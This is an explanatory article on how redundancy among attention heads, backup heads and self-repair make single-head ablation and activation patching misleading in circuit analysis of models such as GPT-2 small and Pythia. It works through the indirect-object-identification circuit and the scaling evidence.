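# Attention head redundancy and circuit analysis of large language models

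## Attention heads, circuits and what ablation measures

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer language model that carries information from one word to another. A head is redundant when other heads can supply the same information in its absence. Redundancy matters most to circuit analysis, which tries to explain a piece of a model's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it. Circuit analysts often judge a head by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. If other heads can do the same work, performance hardly drops, and the removed head appears to contribute nothing even if it does a great deal in ordinary use.

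### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which several heads run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector at a position. Both add to it:

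new x = old x + (sum of the heads' outputs) + (the MLP's output)

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that every layer reads from and writes to. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

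Leaving normalisation aside, the output of one head at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, which is either an earlier position or i itself. W_V extracts information from x_j, and W_O writes it into the stream at position i. The attention weights A_ij, which sum to one over j, set how much each source position contributes. They come from a separate calculation, A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), which compares a "query" at position i with a "key" at each source position.

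An attention head has a query-key half, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value half, which determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, because once the attention weights are fixed, a source token's effect on the output does not depend on how those weights were computed.

An attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, so an experimenter can delete one head's term without changing the layer's other terms. The deletion can still change what later layers compute, because they read the altered sum.

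### What goes in the head's place

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To see what a circuit does by itself, they ablate, or knock out, every node outside it. Ablating a node requires choosing what to replace its output with.

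Write f(x) for the logit margin on prompt x, meaning the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Write f(x; h ← v) for the margin when the vector v takes the place of head h's output and the rest of the model runs on as usual. The common choices are then:

| Method | Margin after the intervention |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | f(x; h ← 0) |
| Mean ablation | f(x; h ← average of h over a reference set of prompts) |
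| Resample ablation | f(x; h ← h(x′)), with x′ another prompt drawn at random |
| Activation patching | f(x; h ← h(y)), with y a prompt built to differ from x in one chosen respect |

Zero ablation sets a head's output to an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, so it removes only what varies across them. If the correct next word is a name in every reference prompt, mean ablation keeps the information that a name comes next and removes only the information about which name it is.

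Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, or it can "spoof" the later layers by giving them a value that suggests a different input or fits no input at all. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant that hurts the model least. On the task described below, the damage from that constant for the median component was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resampling. Most of the measured harm for a typical component therefore came from the replacement value. Redundancy makes ablation understate a head's role while spoofing makes it overstate that role, and a single ablation result can contain both errors.

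Activation patching gives more control than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activation with its saved value. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The grammar is the same in both runs, so it does not affect the comparison.

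Copying a value from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while copying from the clean run into the corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results can differ using a component C that fires if either A or B does. Noising only one of A and B has no effect because the other still works, so an analyst who noised one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, whereas denoising finds both. If C instead needs A and B together, denoising either one alone has no effect, but noising finds both.

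One more distinction does a lot of work in what follows. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow it from the theory of causal inference:

total effect = f(x; h ← v) − f(x)

direct effect = f(x; h ← v, with all later components held at their original values) − f(x)

An ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, which includes any changes the ablation causes in later layers. The direct effect is only what the head's own output adds to the answer's logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, analysts can estimate the direct effect without ablation by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix, with the normalisation factor held fixed. When the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, later components have compensated for the ablation, which is called self-repair. Without self-repair, analysts would expect the total effect to be at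 least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a head should also disrupt the components that depend on it.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard worked example comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and researchers label each head by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. At that margin, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

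A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that perform each step.

Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and write a signal that the name has appeared before, and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) at the final word, "to", read that signal and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. S-inhibition heads change only the half of a name-mover head that determines where it attends, not the half that determines what it copies.

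Wang and colleagues used path patching to alter only the direct route from each head to the logits, substituting activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching the three name movers produced the large drops in the margin. These heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. They also copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name's vector through a name mover's output-value matrices and on to the logits, the same name ranked in the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the right name's logit.

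The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both names should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, whose name is the correct answer. The margin in favor of "Mary" fell to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" higher 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John instead left the margin at 3.64. They concede that someone could have devised this test without the circuit, but the control makes it a fair test of their account.

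Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the margin fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal in a different set-up, and the margin of 2.57 changed by 0.28, or about 11%. The changes were small because other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, had taken over from the removed ones. Read in the usual way, either figure would wrongly imply that the heads which write the answer have almost nothing to do with it.

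### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

If removing the main heads barely changes the margin, one kind of test is not enough to show that a circuit is right, and Wang and colleagues proposed three. Let M be the whole model and F(C) the average margin after mean-ablating everything outside circuit C.

Faithfulness asks that the circuit perform about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

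For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin. A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. If a model ran two identical circuits side by side and needed only one, either would pass alone, and an analyst who found one would have no reason to look for the other. Something close to this happened with IOI, where a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads was about as faithful as the full set.

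Completeness therefore asks that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

In the side-by-side case, if K is the circuit the analyst found, removing K leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still works using its spare circuit, so the gap between the two is large.

Minimality guards against padding. For every head v in the circuit there should be some set K of other heads such that

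|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

The set K makes this test usable when heads are redundant, because a head that seems to have no effect while its substitutes are active may have one once they are removed.

Wang and colleagues' circuit, the best known in the field, passed the minimality test, though some heads only just did, and the weakest accounted for about 1% of the original margin. Twenty-six heads have some 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test completeness on only a sample of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, which shows that the circuit is incomplete even though it is faithful on average. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody has explained.

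Even the 87% figure depends on details of the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed it with small changes. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of the components pushed the typical score well above 100%. Resampling lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Averaging the percentage over prompts gave a higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever establishes that a name comes next, whereas mean ablation already supplies that information.

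The same difficulties appear in newer and larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the three criteria to models of three to four billion parameters that were learning invented labels from examples in the prompt. Replacing the heads outside the circuit with averages over ordinary text lowered the margin in Qwen3-4B from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads, or none at all, gave equally bad results, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. Using averages over matched prompts made that distinction possible, and a circuit of 79 heads then kept about 60% of the margin.

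No single head was necessary when the rest of the model was intact. Removing one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 in Qwen and 0.09 in Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Gao did not run the conditional form of the minimality test, which removes other heads first, so some of these heads may still be necessary in Wang and colleagues' weaker sense. But an analyst who ranked heads by single ablations would have found only small effects, even though these models do the task well.

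### Why the head became the unit

Researchers study heads in large part because it is convenient. The architecture already divides attention into heads, so researchers don't have to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that each head computes its attention independently, which lets an experimenter disable one while the others keep working. Testing each head separately takes one evaluation per head, or 144 for GPT-2 small. MLP layers were harder to study. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged much less success with them and left them out of most of their analysis, and Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them in their main experiments.

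An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on. Many patterns look meaningful, such as a verb attending to its object, but Kadem and Zheng recount evidence that this impression can mislead. Other researchers swapped in very different attention patterns and got the same predictions, and removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. A readable pattern can suggest a hypothesis about a head, but testing it requires an intervention, which is why researchers came to rely heavily on ablation.

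In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool for inspecting attention heads, described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). By June, the public site Neuronpedia offered the tool's displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026). *Beyond Patching* (2026) grades circuit-finding methods by how well they recover the 26 IOI heads. Miller and colleagues had warned against this kind of scoring, because a method can score lower if it uses a different type of ablation from the one used to identify the reference heads.

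Does redundancy make head ablation less informative, and if so, by how much? Does the problem get worse as models grow? Which unit of analysis should replace or supplement the head?

The question about size is the hardest to answer from outside the large AI companies. Ablating a head means changing numbers in the middle of a model's run, which requires access to the weights. Outsiders have that access only to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the companies with the strongest models generally keep theirs private. Cost also favors small models, and Gao and Gao used ones that could run on a single GPU. Inside Google DeepMind, McGrath and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model, and *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, a larger model in the same family. But most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those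 at the frontier.

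## How models compensate for a removed head, and what this hides

GPT-2 small performs surprisingly well without its name mover heads, given that no language model loses an attention head in ordinary use. Researchers have traced this compensation to several mechanisms. Sometimes other heads start copying the answer, or components that had been suppressing it stop doing so. Some of the compensation is an arithmetic side effect of the normalisation and softmax steps in every transformer. The mechanism affects whether a small ablation effect is misleading.

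### Backup heads

After knocking out the three name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching and identified the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the answer. These are the backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them already behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

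Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together contributed 0.57 directly to the margin before the removal and 1.68 after it, which helped limit the fall in the margin to 0.28. The backups' contribution grew as more of the name movers were removed, while that of a matched set of random heads stayed flat. To test whether this increase supported the margin, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin dropped by a further 0.57 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), so the increase does support the margin. But the drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably compensated for this second intervention too.

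*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) combines the name movers' output-value matrices with the query-key matrices of later heads to show how copying a name changes later attention to that name. After a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend to that name less. When the name mover is absent, they attend to the name again, and because they copy whatever they attend to, the name still reaches the output. This explanation is incomplete, because McDougall and colleagues also found that the copied name's own direction in the residual stream was not the main driver of the response.

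Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that some of the backup heads move names on ordinary text even when no head has been ablated. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying names. They suggest that many layers work by improving a draft prediction in the residual stream. On this account, an early head that does a job also writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the stream still indicates that the job is needed, and a later head with the same ability does it.

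They call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculative. It has some support from heads in GPT-2 medium that contribute less when their own output is added back into their input. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, are counterexamples because neither type seems to have substitutes in later layers.

### Components that stop suppressing the answer

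Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name on the IOI task, but McDougall and colleagues showed that it does something useful on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. When that prediction is strong, head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

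On the IOI task, the name movers increase the model's prediction of "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce it again, though not enough to change the answer. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction that triggers this suppression, so the two heads suppress "Mary" less and the model recovers part of the lost margin. McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct effect before and after the removal, and found that the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

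Neurons in MLP layers also cancel part of a head's output and stop when the head is removed, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the head's direct effect is x. The model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, but nothing has taken over the head's function.

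A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so an analyst cannot simply disable a fixed list of repair neurons.

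McGrath and colleagues separate erasure from self-repair in the strict sense using a toy model in which a component contributes x to an output y. Under complete erasure, later components cancel x, so y is zero whether or not the component is there. Under complete self-repair, later components add nothing while the component works and add x when it is missing, so y equals x in both cases. Ablating the component therefore leaves y unchanged under either mechanism, even though a self-repaired component supplies all of y in normal operation and an erased one adds nothing to it.

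### Rescaling and redistribution

Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps predict the right token usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components that predict it. Removing that head shortens the stream, the new divisor S′ is smaller than S, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right answer's logit for a head with nothing downstream of it except the normalisation as

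change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The original logit is usually much larger than any one head's contribution, so a small change in scale can offset much of the effect of removing a head. For example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

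Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio exceeded one on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been pushing it up. No attention or MLP layer came after that head, so only the normalisation could have caused this. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to compute it.

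Normalisation rescaling explains little of how backup heads take over from removed heads on the IOI task. When Gong and colleagues repeated their measurement with the normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the intact model, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their increase in importance.

Softmax causes a similar problem inside a single head. Attention weights must sum to one, so lowering one of them raises the others. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three source positions, attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Deleting the attention score for either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Deleting both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

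In this case the head itself may show a large ablation effect. The hidden components are the earlier ones, which wrote the information that set its queries and keys. Gradients do not help. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an experimenter nudges one quantity slightly, and many fast substitutes for ablation rely on it. If every position with substantial weight contributes the same amount c to the answer, the gradient for the score at position j is

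s_j × [c(1 − s_j) − c × (sum of the other weights)] = 0

where s_j is the attention weight at j. The bracket vanishes because the other weights sum to 1 − s_j.

Edin and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking task. In cases where more than one position contributed to the answer, they deleted the two largest attention scores, separately and together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effect at the head, before later components could respond, so backup heads and suppressors cannot explain the gap. They then built an attribution method that corrects for it.

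### How much of the loss models make up

Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations and so might favor spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

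In the examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. MLP layers that had pushed the answer down pushed less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variation across prompts.

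Dropout is not necessary for self-repair. The name "Hydra" fits only part of the result. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, later attention layers did much of the compensating, but by the time they reached layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the answer.

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B and similar tests on other models. They measured self-repair as

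self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, across model families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still caused a small but visible drop in the logit.

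Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head, the model made up for almost none of the head's lost contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to how much removing them hurt the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

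*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supports the view that several routes operate together. When the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from the same small model, Pythia-410M, one after another, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell until almost none was left by the tenth removal. Compensation through reduced copy suppression therefore has a limit, because once the suppression is gone it cannot be reduced further. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the same response in the backups as full removal, so part of what triggers them must arrive by other routes.

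Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea of many mechanisms. They treat an ablation as a dose λ of a removed signal and find that the response of a later unit follows a straight line:

response = own contribution + γλ

On a task of judging factual claims, 68 of the 81 directions examined in four models fitted this law. The slope γ is the same with and without an ablation. On this account, a later unit always offsets a fixed share of the signal, and removing the signal removes the offset without any repair taking place.

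This describes suppression well and agrees with the roughly linear responses that McGrath and colleagues saw, but I don't think it rules out backup heads. A head whose contribution rises steadily as the name movers are removed would also show a linear response, and the model would still depend on that head for the answer once they were gone.

### What removing one head at a time can miss

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each supply a margin of 3, and having both adds nothing further.

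| Heads removed | Margin | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

The interaction effect is the part of the joint damage that the separate ablations do not add up to:

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B) = 3 − 0 − 0 = 3

If each head had independently supplied half of the margin, the separate ablations would have shown 1.5 each and the interaction would be zero.

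If n heads are interchangeable, removing any n − 1 of them has no visible effect. The behaviour changes only when all n are removed, so the whole effect is an interaction among all n. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. An analyst could test every pair and triple and still miss a behaviour that four interchangeable heads support.

Compensation in real models is usually partial. If later components make up a fraction r of the loss, then

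observed effect = (1 − r) × direct effect

If the model compensates for a fraction r of a removed head's direct effect, then with r at 0.7, a direct effect of 3 is measured as 0.9. The ranking of heads stays the same if r is equal for all of them, but it can change if r varies. A head with a direct effect of 2 and an r of 0.9 has a measured effect of 0.2, so it ranks below a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and no compensation. If r exceeds one, the measured effect is negative and a useful head looks harmful.

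Rushing and Nanda offer a partial defence of circuit discovery. They argue that an analyst only has to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in the measured effects may leave the right heads above the threshold. They accept that this can fail on narrow tasks, where compensation may be complete. Most circuit analyses study such tasks. On IOI, for example, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

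Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Suppose the margin is the larger of two heads' outputs, 3 from the main head and 2 from the backup. A third head also outputs 2, but that output is unused. Slightly changing or deleting either the backup or the third head leaves the margin at 3. The two heads have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so any score based only on these must rank them equally. Once the main head is removed, deleting the backup lowers the margin from 2 to 0, while deleting the third head still has no effect.

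Perfect dormancy is an extreme case, and the IOI backups already contribute something in the intact model. Even so, the best intact-model score that Gong and colleagues tried ranked a documented backup above another head only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, instead measures how each head's effect changes after the main heads are removed. The proof doesn't rule out other approaches, such as inspecting the weights for heads that can copy names or checking whether the same heads are active on different text.

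Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, derive a related limit for two connected heads. Let head A feed head B, and summarise their outputs as numbers a and b. Patching A lets B recompute, and in the simplest case b then follows a line, b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its original value a₀. The term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in every one of these runs. An analyst can add any multiple of it to a theory of the model without changing the fit to the single-head data, though the theories will disagree about what happens when both heads change.

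In trained models the outputs scatter around the line, so the interaction is not completely hidden. Still, in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that this interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. An interaction that an experiment could miss is not necessarily large. When they tested whether the effect of a name mover's output depends on an S-inhibition head, changing that head while holding the name mover's output fixed altered the effect by a median of only 2.62%. They regard this result as exploratory.

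### Interaction effects inside activation patching

Interactions do not arise only when an experimenter changes several heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that one is already part of the standard single-head measurement. Noising measures what a head is worth while the rest of the model has the right information, and denoising measures what it can do without that help. They call the denoising result the pure effect, and the two are related by

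noising effect = pure effect + interaction

Name mover 9.9 has a pure effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which add up to a noising effect of 0.294. Its pure effect is the largest of all 144 heads, but noising it in a clean run changes little, and it ranks only twelfth by noising effect. Four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between fourth and twelfth by pure effect, but between fifteenth and 128th by noising effect. In the two-head example, A would have a pure effect of 3, a noising effect of 0 and an interaction of −3. This is the same redundancy as before, with the opposite sign because the comparison now starts from a run in which neither head has the answer.

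Ranking heads by their pure effect creates a different problem, because it scores duplicate token heads close to zero. Their signal about the repeated name is useful only if the S-inhibition heads and name movers also have clean input. An analyst who switched from noising to denoising would find the name movers but miss the heads that determine where they attend.

The size of the interaction depends partly on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction is therefore zero if the later computation is linear.

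Noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.996, when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. Choosing very similar prompts is not a reliable solution, though. In GPT-2 small, merely swapping the two names shrank the interactions, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

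The backup heads also did not all behave as expected. Removing the name movers barely changed the effect of ablating three of the four backups that most resemble them. The effect of ablating head 10.2 did rise as expected, from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Gong and colleagues measured what the eight backups wrote to the output as a group, whereas these figures come from removing each backup separately. The remaining backups may compensate for the missing one, which would make the two sets of results consistent.

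### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers have long known about this difficulty. On a simple counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The theory implies that neither rock caused the break, because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has the same problem, because ablation is a counterfactual test.

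If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together, its breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock lands first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, philosophers call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Ordinary ablation finds the main head only to the extent that the backup fails to compensate for its removal. If compensation is complete, the model's output doesn't change, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's rock. Mueller's claim that ablation would find the main cause and miss only the backup is too optimistic in that case.

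In cases of preemption, an analyst can identify the main head with a direct-effect measurement, then remove it and see which heads become important. With simultaneous overdetermination, no head stands out as the one to remove first, so the analyst may have to search over sets of heads.

In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in neural networks usually add up, so each cause tends to have some effect of its own. A year later, Edin and colleagues studied two attention scores that come close, because both are active at once and deleting either has a disproportionately small effect. But both scores are within one head, so it remains unclear how often whole heads overdetermine an answer.

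Missing a few components may not be acceptable, even when there are many to search, because ablation could systematically miss certain kinds of information. Mueller suggests this would happen if models encode those kinds more redundantly than others, though this has not yet been shown. The puzzles about rocks concern all-or-nothing events, while a head's measured influence comes in degrees. This difference matters less in practice because analysts usually apply a threshold to decide which heads enter the circuit, and so treat a head with a small measured effect as playing no part.

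### Reading small and large ablation effects

A null result from removing a head shows that the model did not need the head on the prompts tested, given the chosen replacement value and with later components free to respond. Readers often draw the much stronger conclusion that the model does not use the head. A null result can occur because the head writes nothing relevant, but also because a later component cancels what it writes, other heads replace it, or the replacement value carries the same information.

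Measuring a head's direct effect rules out some of these explanations. A name mover with a large direct effect is clearly pushing the output towards the answer, even if ablating it has only a small effect. This measurement doesn't help with heads that work through other heads, such as the duplicate token heads, because they have little direct effect.

An analyst also cannot infer a head's role by following dependencies one step at a time. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, removing an early head can leave the answer unchanged even when that head determines what a later head does and the later head affects the answer.

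A large ablation effect is better evidence than a small one, because compensation makes effects smaller. It shows that the rest of the model could not make up for the intervention on those prompts. It does not show what the head computes, or that the damage came from losing the head's information, since the replacement value may have given later components misleading input. Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for when removing a helpful head reduces performance by more than the head's direct effect, because later components also perform worse. Some of this extra damage comes from losing a signal that later heads needed, and some may be an artefact of the replacement value.

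Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated attention heads on IOI by replacing their outputs with values from corrupted prompts. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped on balance when the circuit was intact, since ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit was ablated, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raised the margin by 1.08. The 4.75 drop therefore includes the effect of that push as well as the loss of the circuit's own contribution.

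Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation divisors during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Another option is to use path patching on only the head's direct path to the output. This leaves the later heads' inputs unchanged, so it does not trigger the backups, but it also leaves out every effect the head has through those later heads.

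## Whether head-level evidence weakens as models grow

The evidence only partly supports the view that ablating a single attention head is less informative in larger models. The reasoning is that a larger model usually has more heads, and so more that could compensate for the one removed. Larger models often do use more heads for the same task, but those heads can be a smaller share of the total, and in some of the larger models tested, one or two heads still account for much of a skill.

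The number of heads in a circuit, their share of all heads and the damage from removing the most important one can change in different directions. Suppose a model with 100 heads has a margin of 4 on some task, and four heads contribute 1 each. A model with 1,000 heads reaches the same margin with eight heads that contribute 0.5 each. The count doubles, the share falls from 4% to 0.8%, and the largest single effect falls from 25% of the margin to 12.5%. The larger model spreads the margin over more heads, but neither model is redundant, because the separate effects add up to the whole margin in both.

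Suppose instead that any one of the eight heads could supply the whole margin alone. A search for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task would return a single head, so the circuit would look smaller than before even though the model had become far more redundant. Head counts therefore don't measure redundancy. Measuring it requires comparing the effects of ablating heads separately and together, but most studies of scale report only head counts or the effects of ablating single heads.

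### Circuits in the Pythia and GPT-2 families

The Pythia models suit this question because EleutherAI trained them all on the same dataset, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for four simple tasks from the models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

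Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components, counting both heads and MLPs, was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. Models from 160 million parameters upwards solved IOI in much the same way, and all of them had name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy-suppression heads. The circuits differed slightly. For example, the one in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads. Tigges and colleagues conclude that, on these tasks, larger models have more heads in the same role, not more specialised heads.

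Tigges and colleagues also followed the heads through training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its function, and performance on the task held steady. A function can therefore shift between heads even in a small model, though they leave open whether self-repair explains it.

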